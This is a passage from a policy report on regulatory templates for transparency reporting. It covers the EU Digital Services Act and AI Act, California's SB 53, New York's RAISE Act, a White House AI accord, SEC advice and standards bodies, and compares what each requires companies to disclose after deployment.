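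The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) then made reporting compulsory. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* set out the templates, and companies had to start collecting data for them in July 2025. The table compares some of the templates' fields with what Bommasani and colleagues say voluntary reports usually contain.

| Voluntary reports | DSA templates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Government removal requests, and the number of items they covered | Orders to act against illegal content, and the number of items they covered, by EU country | Kept |
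| Government requests for information about users | Orders to provide information, by EU country | Kept |
| Share of government requests the platform complied with | Median time taken to carry out an order | Replaced |
| Removals by type of rule violation | Moderation on the platform's own initiative, by common categories | Kept and standardised |
| Not among the usual contents | Accuracy of automated moderation in each official EU language | Added |
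| Not among the usual contents | Number of moderators by language | Added |

The removal requests are the most persuasive match. Google's 2010 report listed 398 requests from Brazil covering more than 19,000 items, and the EU template likewise has separate columns for orders and the items in them. The distinction is useful because a single order can cover thousands of posts, but a drafter unfamiliar with such reports might easily have missed it. The Commission probably dropped the compliance rate because a company can refuse a request but must obey a valid order.

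All three Santa Clara themes have counterparts in the DSA. Platforms publish numbers, submit a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, and report what happened to complaints. This overlap is consistent with the Principles having influenced the DSA, but neither the Principles nor any company's report appears in the regulation's own stated reasons.

Early transparency reports influenced the Digital Services Act template partly through their faults. In *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission explains that earlier reports differed so much in format and in how companies interpreted the categories that they were difficult to compare. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) had made the same complaint about voluntary reports, which often did not disclose how companies had added up their figures.

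The DSA required reports before the Commission's templates existed, and 19 platforms submitted them in the first round. These reports contained new kinds of information. For example, X disclosed that it had more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English, and at most two each for several other languages, including Polish and Italian. The drafters of the templates could therefore learn from a decade of voluntary reports and from compulsory ones in various formats.

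Early reports helped determine what the EU required, but it took a law, not just expectations, to keep companies reporting. Bommasani and colleagues describe a steep decline in new voluntary reporting by major platforms after 2021, and X stopped updating its voluntary transparency site.

### What the first harmonised reports allowed readers to compare

When companies published the first reports using the new templates, the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) said that readers could now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms in areas such as scams, cyber violence and the protection of minors. They could also check each report against the DSA Transparency Database, which collects individual statements of reasons and now uses the same categories.

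Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) carried out this check for eight large platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, using 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. The table shows how often some of these platforms acted on their own initiative against breaches of their terms. The figures from the two sources should roughly match.

| Platform | Actions in the harmonised report | Actions in the database |
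|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.81 million | 183.87 million |
| Pinterest | 184.34 million | 168.57 million |
| TikTok | 258.69 million | 169.18 million |
| Snapchat | 19.79 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.01 million | 0.15 million |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 29.95 million | 0.17 million |

Facebook's and Pinterest's figures in the two sources agree to within 10%, but YouTube's report lists about 176 times as many actions as the database. The researchers cannot tell which YouTube figure is more accurate, or whether the company made an error or counted different things. But the common format let them find the discrepancy with software. They could also compare appeals, the languages moderators speak and the types of violation, which would previously have meant reconciling eight sets of headings by hand.

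All eight platforms had problems following the instructions, some of them clerical. TikTok used country codes for seven languages, and YouTube entered a link to a PDF instead of the number of users. Trujillo and colleagues recommend an automatic check before publication, which would catch most mistakes of this kind.

The meaning of some fields was also unclear. Google complained that the Commission had not explained precisely how to count users. Google's method produced 47 million signed-in YouTube users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Adding every business and foreign tourist would still not explain the figure. Platforms also seemed to disagree about when moderation counts as automated. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

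The accuracy figures by language, which had no precedent in the usual voluntary reports, were especially patchy. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content. These gaps are weak evidence that a voluntary precedent helps by showing in advance whether companies hold the data. The evidence is weak because platforms had been counting removals for years, and several still produced totals that did not match.

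Trujillo and colleagues conclude that the templates improved the reports' structure more than the consistency of their meaning. A usage template for AI could have the same problem. Two providers could both report a correctly formatted number in a "conversations" column, even if only one of them counts messages sent after an hour's silence as a new conversation.

### A proposal for transparency reports on AI models

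Bommasani and colleagues drew on the platforms' experience when they proposed regular transparency reports for foundation models in February 2024. They wanted to establish the practice while the industry was still young, whereas platforms had started reporting only after public concern about surveillance and censorship.

"Foundation Model Transparency Reports" proposes six principles for AI companies' reports, drawing on the transparency reports of social media platforms. The better platform reports already followed three of them: they gathered information in one place, arranged it under predictable headings and supplied the context needed to understand it. The other three were meant to correct common failings. Someone other than the company should decide what the report covers, all companies should use the same indicators, and each should explain how it calculated its figures.

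Bommasani and colleagues used the 100 indicators of the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index as the contents of their proposed reports. A company that withheld information would keep the empty field in its report and, where possible, explain why it was empty. They also suggested that companies publish the reports wherever they distribute a model, and that governments consider collecting them in one database, as the EU does for platforms.

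They then assembled a sample report from the best existing disclosures of nine developers, with entries for 82 indicators. No major developer had disclosed enough to provide an example for the other 18, which included several on labour, usage and impact. The first company to publish such a figure would set a precedent, as Google did in 2010.

These 18 gaps could be used to test whether precedent matters. Of the 100 indicators, 43 matched a requirement in at least one of the six government policies. If governments tend to require what companies have already shown to be possible, that share should be lower among the 18 undisclosed indicators than among the other 82. Bommasani and colleagues do not report this comparison, but they note that none of the policies covered the labour behind training data, where company disclosure was also poor. Even a lower share would not prove that precedent matters,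 because companies may have lobbied against the same requirements that they declined to meet voluntarily. Their reluctance would then explain both the missing disclosures and the missing requirements.

The proposal led 14 companies to submit reports on the 100 indicators for the index's next edition, in May 2024. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) calls these "rudimentary forms" of the transparency reports that governments had asked for in voluntary codes. The companies disclosed new information for an average of 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal processes to produce the reports. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training.

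Participation then fell, and some of the new disclosures stopped. AI21 Labs, for example, reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but none of the three in 2025. Its earlier report still shows that a company can produce these figures, so a regulator could cite it if a developer claimed that doing so was impossible. But after one year of disclosure, readers' expectations were not strong enough to keep even AI21 Labs reporting them.

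*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also claims that the 2023 edition was incorporated into the AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and into a bill in the US Congress. Its researchers were well placed to know whom they had talked to, but they have an interest in claiming influence, and they do not identify which provisions came from the index.

Thirty of the index's 100 indicators match requirements in the AI Act, more than for any other policy, but this overlap does not establish whether the index influenced the Act. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, only two months after the index appeared, and the Act covers subjects that the index did not, such as the maximum length of text a model can process. To trace any influence, someone would have to compare drafts of the Act from before and after October 2023 and look for new requirements that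 resemble particular indicators.

### A template written under a legal duty

The EU's template for summarising training content, by contrast, came from a legal requirement. Under the AI Act, the summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office, so the office had to write one whether or not companies had developed a good format themselves.

The European Commission began developing its template for public summaries of AI training content with a public consultation between July and September 2024, which drew more than 430 responses. It then presented a preliminary approach to people involved in drafting the Code of Practice and invited written comments. The final version takes into account comments from 111 stakeholders, including AI companies, copyright holders, academics, civil society groups and public authorities, according to the Commission's *Explanatory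 Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

The template has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and its model and gives the size of the training data in broad ranges. For text, the ranges are less than one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and more than ten trillion. In the second, the provider describes the sources of the data: public datasets, private datasets, material collected from the internet, user data, synthetic data and any other sources. In the third, it explains how it respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

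Much of this comes from the AI Act. An explanatory passage suggests listing the main data collections and describing other sources in words, while protecting trade secrets. The level of detail reflects a compromise between the interests involved. For material from the internet, a large provider lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken, while a small company lists the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer. For data licensed from copyright holders, the provider only has to confirm that licences exist and tick the type of content, because the copyright holders already know what they agreed to.

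Earlier voluntary documents had little traceable influence on the template. It mentions model cards once, as something a provider can link to for further information. In its notice, the Commission explains the choice of fields by citing the Act and the consultation, and does not mention datasheets or the Transparency Index. The template has no direct equivalent of two of the opening questions in a datasheet, why the dataset was created and who funded it. A datasheet also covers only one dataset, while the summary covers everything used to train a model.

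The list of data sources in the Commission's template closely resembles the categories in the 2025 Transparency Index, which include public datasets, web crawling, licensed data, usage data and synthetic data. The Commission approved the template in July 2025, before the index came out in December. The index may have followed the template, or both may have followed the way developers usually talk about data.

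Voluntary documents could still have influenced the template indirectly. A company might have sent the AI Office its model card to show what level of detail was reasonable, or a copyright holder might have sent a datasheet to show what companies could do. Comparing the consultation responses with successive drafts would show whether a field changed after someone submitted such a document.

This case shows that a regulator can produce a usable form without a strong tradition of voluntary documentation, as long as the law sets a purpose and the people affected can comment. But the drafters had an easier task than they would with post-deployment information, because a provider has or can get most of the facts about its training data before release.

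### Easy and flattering measures

If early reports influence later templates, companies have a reason to publish figures that make them look good. Bommasani and colleagues note that platforms could choose what to measure and how, and that critics regarded some of the platforms' reports as marketing. For instance, a count of deleted posts makes a company look active but doesn't show how many harmful posts it missed.

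Companies may also mislabel the figures they publish voluntarily. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of figures on child sexual exploitation, describes a chart by the messaging company Discord labelled as reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Discord's numbers were considerably smaller than the Center's own, and the study concluded that the chart showed a different measure. Anyone who copied the label into a template would have repeated the mistake.

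A compulsory template can contain flattering measures too. Suppose that 1,000 of a million posts break the rules. Software that flags nothing is right about the other 999,000, so its accuracy is 99.9%, even though it has missed every violation. In the DSA reports, YouTube gave the accuracy of its automated moderation of users' content as 98.9% and its recall, the share of violations it finds, as 0.15%. Facebook reported accuracy of 100% and recall of 52%.

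Readers can spot the problem because the template requires both numbers. The main advantage of having someone outside the company choose the fields is that they can put an awkward figure next to a flattering one. For AI misuse, Bommasani and colleagues suggest random sampling, which some platforms already use to estimate how common hate speech is. A regulator could propose such a measure before any company volunteered it, although a successful voluntary trial would make it harder to dismiss as impractical.

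### Terms that open-model providers cannot meet

The companies that publish the most detailed usage reports run their own chat services. A template based on their reports could require the number of conversations or the share of users in each country, which the provider of an open model often cannot know. Such a provider would, at best, leave most fields blank. The template could also make the provider look secretive for lacking this data, or discourage companies from releasing open models.

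The platforms had a milder version of this problem. Reporting accuracy by language makes sense for a text-based service, but Pinterest consists mainly of images. Trujillo and colleagues recommend letting companies supply an alternative in such cases, under set conditions and with an explanation, so that software can still read the exceptions.

The training-content template, which also applies to open models, offers another solution. A company that modifies someone else's model has to describe only the data it added, and it links to the original provider's summary if one is available. A post-deployment template could similarly let the provider of an open model report what it knows and link to figures from the main hosts and deployers, so that nobody would have to make up missing figures.

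Templates are more likely to account for open models from the start if open-model providers and hosts publish documentation early. If the only precedents come from OpenAI and Anthropic, drafters may treat a hosted chat service as the normal case and add open models as an exception at the end.

### When a poor format becomes fixed

A flawed early format can be hard to replace, even if everyone can see what is wrong with it, and replacing it gets harder the longer it is used. Companies build software to produce the required figures, researchers want the same data series every year, and a change to a legal form may need a new round of consultation.

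The DSA Transparency Database shows how this can happen. Researchers had pointed out that it had no clear way to record action against a whole account, as opposed to a single post. The Commission adjusted the database in 2025 to match the new templates, but left this problem and several others unresolved. In the second half of the year, Pinterest gave the type of content as "other" in all of its entries, and Meta did so in more than 75% of its entries, all of which concerned accounts.

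Regular revision makes early mistakes easier to fix, but it does not guarantee that they will be fixed. The Commission has said that it will review the training-content template where necessary, in light of experience and changes in technology. The DSA rules let companies correct published reports or update their methods if they mark each version and keep the old ones available for five years. The database was also revised, but the revision did not fix the problem that researchers had reported.

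Revising a template too much can also make it impossible to measure trends reliably, as happened when the Transparency Index changed nearly all its indicators. A compromise would be to keep a few basic fields stable and, whenever a field has to change, report it under both the old and new definitions for one period. If a provider's count for that period was 10 million under the old definition and 12 million under the new one, readers could see that the 20% increase came from the change in definition.

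Having outsiders draft a template helps prevent self-serving formats, but it doesn't prevent lock-in, since regulators wrote the database's categories. It would be more useful for a regulator to test a form before adopting it, by having several different companies complete it and asking researchers to compare the results. The researchers would probably have noticed YouTube's user counts and Meta's "other" entries within weeks.

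Lock-in is also more likely when only one format exists at the start of drafting, because drafters with nothing to compare it to are likely to miss its weaknesses and accept its assumptions. For AI usage, drafters still have a choice, because OpenAI and Anthropic count different units. Neither unit suits agents well, so a regulator that adopted either one unchanged would lock in a measure that is already becoming less useful.

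## Governments and regulators that could require a template

A public authority can require companies to file a report, and it can protect the secrets in that report and penalise companies that don't file or that file false information. A voluntary group can write an equally good form but has to persuade companies to complete it. For example, the companies that declined to submit a report to the Foundation Model Transparency Index did not break any rule.

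Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, the AI Office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can ask for information in a simple request, which the company may decline, or demand it in a formal decision. If the company ignores a decision, the Office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €5 million a day.

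Companies also have more reason to trust an authority with commercial secrets than to trust a campaign group or a competitor with them. The AI Office may use information it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, and California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law. An authority can also collect figures that companies might breach competition law by sharing with one another. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could each give an agency their monthly customer numbers for each country, and the agency could publish the total.

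### Requiring disclosure and fixing its format

An authority may be able to require disclosure but not set its format, or the reverse. NIST has written detailed templates for documenting AI models but cannot make anyone use them. California requires developers to publish certain facts but has no standard form for them. The EU requires summaries of training data and reports on content moderation, and sets the format of both.

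If regulators require disclosure without setting a template, companies may report figures that can't be compared, such as flagged conversations at one company and banned accounts at another. Companies can also skip the fields that make them look bad if a template is voluntary.

The AI Office might be able to create a small template through its requests for information, which have to specify what it needs, why and by when. If it sent the same questions and definitions to several chatbot companies, their answers would be comparable. But the Office would collect the answers to enforce the AI Act, and the companies would not have to publish them.

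### The EU's template for monitoring plans

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. It defines this monitoring as everything a provider does to collect and review experience with its systems to spot any need for immediate corrective or preventive action (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The provider describes how it will do this in a post-market monitoring plan.

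The European Union's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* reproduces the old text, which required the Commission to adopt a template for post-market monitoring plans and a list of required elements by 2 February 2026. The Commission had to do this through an implementing act, a set of detailed rules with legal force. In November 2025, it proposed giving up this power as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI.

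The final regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, removed the power but requires the Commission to adopt "guidance, including a template" by 2 September 2027. The Commission must first take the utmost account of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The new Article 72(3) does not specify whether providers have to use the template, but it is voluntary according to the regulation's introductory explanation. Providers still have to write a post-market monitoring plan and include it in their technical documentation. An overview on IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments, lists guidelines on post-market monitoring among the documents in preparation.

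The start date of the monitoring duty is less clear. The regulation postpones three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The monitoring duty is in Article 72, which belongs to a different chapter that the regulation does not postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats the duty as applying to AI in many regulated products since 2 August 2026.

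However, one of the postponed sections contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is unclear which providers would have to comply with Article 72. Although Article 72 has no explicit date, the later dates are therefore the more convincing reading. Latvia's central bank gives the same dates for incident reporting.

Many existing systems may never need a monitoring plan. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. For example, a company that starts selling a recruitment tool to private employers in November 2027 and never changes its design significantly would not need a plan, but a competitor that launches a similar tool in January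 2028 would.

The new timetable also gives companies less time to prepare with the template before their duties begin. Under the original dates, they would have had six months. If the Commission meets its deadline, providers of AI for recruitment and other listed uses will now have three months, though those whose AI is part of a regulated product will have 11 months.

### A monitoring plan is not a report of results

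A monitoring plan describes what a provider intends to check, and the results appear later in other documents. Even a compulsory template for the plan would therefore not have shown how AI systems were performing.

Suppose the provider of a recruitment tool plans to compare the share of women and men that the tool shortlists each month, and to investigate if the women's rate falls below 80% of the men's. In March, the tool shortlists 120 of 1,000 women and 160 of 1,000 men:

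12% ÷ 16% = 0.75

The result is below the threshold, so the provider has to investigate. The plan would include the 80% threshold and the monthly schedule, but not the figure of 0.75, the number of applicants or the outcome of the investigation. Even an excellent plan would therefore not show whether the product is discriminatory.

The public would not normally see the plan either, because technical documentation is for regulators and the bodies that certify systems. Under the amended Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents they need for their work through the market surveillance authority, in a machine-readable format. An equality body could therefore examine the plan for the recruitment tool, but a rejected applicant or a journalist would have no similar right.

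EU law on medical devices shows that legislators can require both a monitoring plan and a report of the results. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices have to write periodic safety update reports in addition to their monitoring plans. These reports summarise what the monitoring found and include sales volume, an estimate of the size and characteristics of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often people use it. Article 72 of the AI Act does not require an equivalent report. If the EU added one, a common template would be much more useful for the report than for the plan, since authorities could compare results between systems and over time.

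### Flexibility and its costs

The regulation gives two reasons for dropping the binding template: the EU should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and providers should be free to design a monitoring system that suits their organisation.

The second reason is somewhat persuasive. The maker of software that reads hospital scans needs to follow up missed diagnoses, while the maker of a recruitment tool needs to compare outcomes between groups of applicants. A single detailed form could lead both to choose checks that are easy to describe but not very useful. Many manufacturers also have monitoring procedures under other product laws, and it makes sense for them to extend those procedures to AI instead of running separate ones.

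But according to the same regulation, delayed standards made the Act more burdensome than expected, and timely guidance reduces the risk of countries applying it differently. A binding template could have helped with both problems. Without one, a small company has to work out for itself what a sufficient plan looks like, and authorities in two countries may disagree about whether its plan qualifies. A large company with a compliance department can cope with this uncertainty more easily.

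A template can also have some fixed fields and still let providers choose their own methods. Every provider could state who is responsible for monitoring, which data it collects from deployers, how often it reviews the data and what result would trigger action. The scan-reading company and the recruitment company would give different answers, but a regulator would know where to find each answer.

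The EU still prescribes other forms in the same regulation. The AI Office has to develop a questionnaire template for deployers that assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. The Commission has to create a simplified technical documentation form for small and mid-sized companies. Companies that choose the simplified route must use this form, and certification bodies must accept it. That guarantee is a good reason to use the form, but the regulation contains no such guarantee for the monitoring template. The Commission could encourage companies to use the monitoring template by explaining in its guidance how far a completed one would satisfy Article 72.

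AI in machinery will be handled separately, through the EU's machinery law. The Commission has to add requirements to that law that reflect the AI Act's monitoring and incident rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A company that sells both factory robots and recruitment software may therefore have to follow two sets of monitoring rules, whose formats could differ.

The move to a voluntary template hurts small companies and regulators but does only minor harm to public disclosure. Researchers who want to know how often AI systems fail would gain little from a standard format for plans they cannot read.

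### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Article 72 covers high-risk systems, while the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers the models that many of those systems are built on. Providers that sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree to monitor their models after release for evidence that a systemic risk has become unacceptable. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, searching public forums and software repositories for patterns of use, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. The Code also mentions collecting information on breaches of a model's usage restrictions.

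The provider uses the findings to decide whether its Model Report needs an update. For its most capable models, it generally has to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. These reports could regularly record what a company learned from real use. The Code lists what a Model Report should cover but doesn't set standard fields for usage or misuse, so two providers could describe the same problem with different measures.

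Signatories to the Code publish a summary of their Model Report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary describes the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment in general terms. A company could follow the Code without publishing its number of users, the share of requests it blocked or any specific findings from monitoring.

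The Code's transparency chapter includes a standard Model Documentation Form. It covers facts such as a model's release date, distribution channels and training energy, most of which the provider knows at release. The Code encourages providers to consider publishing them but does not require it. The form shows that drafters could agree on fields for general-purpose models, and some of its entries would be useful background in a post-deployment report.

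The amended AI Act also requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether a code of practice is adequate, and to regularly monitor whether the code achieves its aims. Readers could learn from these reviews whether the monitoring commitments work overall, even if individual Model Reports stay confidential. For example, the Commission could publish how many signatories submitted updates on time and how many of those updates included data from actual use.

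### Transparency reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires all frontier developers to publish a transparency report for each new model. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and comply with a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

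According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's "transparency report" is due before or when a developer makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. This timing makes it more like a model card than like the social media reports of the same name, which appear periodically and cover past events.

Its contents fit that timing. Another law firm, ZwillGen, lists them as the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output and the intended uses. Large developers also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The contact details are the most relevant item after deployment because users can report problems through them, but the developer does not have to publish how many people do so or what it finds.

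Suppose a developer releases a model in January with a complete transparency report. By December the model has 50 million users, and the developer has banned 200,000 accounts. The developer must publish another transparency report only if it releases a substantially modified version of the model. Either way, the law does not require it to disclose the number of users or banned accounts.

The framework contains a little more about what happens after release, such as how a company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. But like the EU's monitoring plan, it describes procedures, not their results. Developers must review the framework at least once a year, and if they make a material modification, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (DLA Piper, 2025). Readers can therefore see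 why a company changed its rules, although the law does not define "material modification".

SB 53 lists the required contents but doesn't provide a form. A developer can include the information in a longer document, such as a system card, so readers may have to search for the same item under different headings. Developers can redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow. A post-deployment template could use the same redaction rule.

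New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach as California's law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports about their models, and neither law contains a standard form for reporting usage, misuse or feedback. The RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will publish annual reports. If that office and California's agencies agreed on common headings, the largest developers could use one document for both states.

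Under SB 53, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public instead receives anonymised reports from the state. These will include the Office's annual summary of safety incidents and annual reports from the attorney general based on whistleblowers' disclosures, according to The National Law Review.

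### The White House accord

At the federal level, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
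- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the others and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The controls cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are also meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unintended ways. Part of this is post-deployment monitoring, and the reports to the board could contain the kind of information that outsiders lack. But the accord, as Mascellino describes it, doesn't require the reports to be published or to follow a set format.

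*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists three tasks for the companies to complete by 31 December 2026: forming the internal team, hiring the auditor, and announcing a roadmap for technical safety controls. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

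A company could therefore meet the December deadlines by hiring an auditor and announcing a timetable, before the auditor has examined anything. The accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

It could still lead to a template, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. For example, if each auditor had to report how many times a deployed model accessed a system without permission, the companies would need to agree on what counts as access and whether to include failed attempts. If six large companies used the same definitions, other companies would probably find them hard to ignore. But unless the government or outside experts helped draft the template, the companies would be choosing the measures by which others judge them.

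### Advice to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, could require disclosure from public companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. Its rules cover public companies in every industry, including banks, retailers and hospital chains.

In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that the agency issue guidance on AI disclosure. Under the recommendation, a company would define what it means by "artificial intelligence" and disclose any mechanisms its board has for overseeing the use of AI. It would also report separately on how AI affects its internal operations and its dealings with consumers, where those effects are material.

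The second half of this recommendation concerns post-deployment information. For example, a bank might disclose that AI handles a third of its customer complaints, or that it employs fewer people because of an automated system. Information on internal operations could be especially useful, since companies often don't disclose how AI affects their workforce.

But the committee only advises the SEC, so its recommendation does not require companies to disclose anything. Even if the SEC adopted it, the figures would not be comparable, since each company would define AI for itself. A bank that counted only chatbots and a bank that also counted fraud-detection software would report very different levels of use. A shared definition would fix this, although companies might then have to report technology that their investors do not care about.

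The other limitation is that companies can leave out information that isn't material to investors. A large bank, for example, might not have to report that its AI system wrongly refused loans to 500 people. Securities disclosure can provide information on costs, jobs and business risks, but it is a poor substitute for reports on harm to users.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has powers that would make a template work. It already requires companies to file financial statements in a machine-readable format with standard tags, and it can punish false statements about AI without AI-specific rules. In 2024, for example, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over misleading claims about their use of AI. If the SEC wanted comparable AI disclosures, it could add a few tagged fields to reports that companies already file.

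### What each measure requires

The table compares the measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Content on events after deployment | Main audience | Format | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, monitoring plan | Methods of monitoring, not results | Regulators and certification bodies | Voluntary template due by September 2027 | Duty most likely starts in December 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Relevant findings from monitoring, in Model Reports | AI Office | List of contents, no standard fields for usage or misuse | In use by signatories |
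| California, SB 53 transparency reports | A contact route, but no usage or misuse figures | The public | List of contents, no form | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act transparency reports | No standard usage or misuse figures | The public | No standard form | From January 2027 |
| White House accord | Reports on controls during deployment | Board committees | None | Voluntary, with deadlines |
| Advice to the SEC | Material effects of a company's use of AI | Investors | None, and each company defines AI | Recommendation |

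The public documents in this table mostly contain information from release day, while the detailed post-deployment information goes to regulators or company boards. Securities disclosure would be an exception only if the SEC acted on the advice.

### Does private filing help public disclosure?

Private filing can make public disclosure easier. A company that has to send an authority accurate figures needs staff and software to produce them, and publishing a selection then takes little extra work. An authority can also combine reports from several companies into totals without revealing any single company's business. Companies will probably also report security flaws more candidly if they know the details will not reach attackers or competitors.

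Confidential reporting can also give companies an excuse to publish less. A developer that has filed a detailed report can tell journalists and researchers that it is already accountable to the government, although outsiders cannot check what it filed or whether anyone read it. In 2026, the Partnership on AI raised the concern that recent laws were pushing information into private channels, which fits the measures above fairly well. However, nobody has shown that these laws caused companies to publish less, and many of the figures involved were not public before.

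Secrecy is a bigger problem when it extends to the rules themselves, because people who cannot see what a government asks for cannot judge whether it asks for enough. Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) that the Trump administration had not publicly released its framework for reviewing frontier models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that an ethics watchdog had sued for information about the review system.

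Annual summaries like California's are a partial remedy, but they will work poorly if there are few reports. If the state received three incident reports in a year, a summary detailed enough to be useful might let readers identify the companies from news stories. The state might then publish only the number of reports, and readers would learn almost nothing about the incidents. Usage figures are easier to combine, since even a few providers could produce a meaningful total, as long as no single company accounted for nearly all of it.

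Private filing is most likely to help if the authority decides in advance what it will publish. With a usage template, for example, each provider could confidentially file its figures by country and industry. The authority could publish worldwide totals immediately and country totals after six months, and mark any figure it withheld to protect a company. Providers would know before filing which figures would become public, and researchers would know when to expect them.

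## Standards organisations and voluntary groups that could write a template

An authority that wants comparable reports can rely on a document from a standards organisation, as the EU does for parts of the AI Act, rather than write the form itself. Companies can also adopt a voluntary template that no law mentions. Pratt and Tanjaya listed ISO/IEC, IEEE, NIST and CEN/CENELEC as possible forums for standardising post-deployment documentation. By December 2026, these bodies had produced standards or drafts on transparency, logging, documentation and quality management, but no common form for figures on usage or misuse.

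### ISO/IEC

The international organisations ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42. Their members are national standards bodies, so a company influences a standard by joining its own country's committee. INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector, represents the United States.

A project starts with a proposal. National bodies must vote for it, and several must promise to send experts. The experts write a draft and revise it after the committee comments. National bodies then vote on the draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the draft needs further technical changes, national bodies vote again on a final version.

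The published standard closest to this subject is ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025). It classifies the information that people may need about an AI system, and explains what each item means and why different readers want it. The final draft also has a clause on constraints on disclosure. The taxonomy could supply a template's vocabulary, but somebody would still have to choose the units, reporting periods and denominators. The standard costs 181 Swiss francs, whereas the European Commission's forms are free to download. The price is small for a company, but could put off a volunteer who wants to check a published figure against its definition.

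The AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative that tracks AI standards, dates the draft of this taxonomy to February 2022, before ChatGPT existed. ISO and IEC published the standard in November 2025, at least 45 months after work on it began.

A second project covers logging, the automatic recording of events in an AI system. *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common logging capabilities and a model for organising the recorded information. ISO/IEC registered the project in March 2024, according to the standards catalogue Genorma. National bodies voted on the draft between November 2025 and February 2026. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project on standards, still listed it as a final draft in September 2026, 30 months after registration.

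Reports would be easier to compare if companies logged the same events. If one company logs every request its model refuses and another logs only those that a separate filter blocks, their refusal counts will differ even when the systems behave identically. A reporting template cannot correct this afterwards if the second company never recorded the other refusals.

### CEN/CENELEC

CEN and CENELEC write European standards. Their members are national standards bodies, and larger countries have more weight in votes. Once CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, members give it the status of a national standard under common rules. The European Commission asked the two organisations for standards to support the AI Act, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them.

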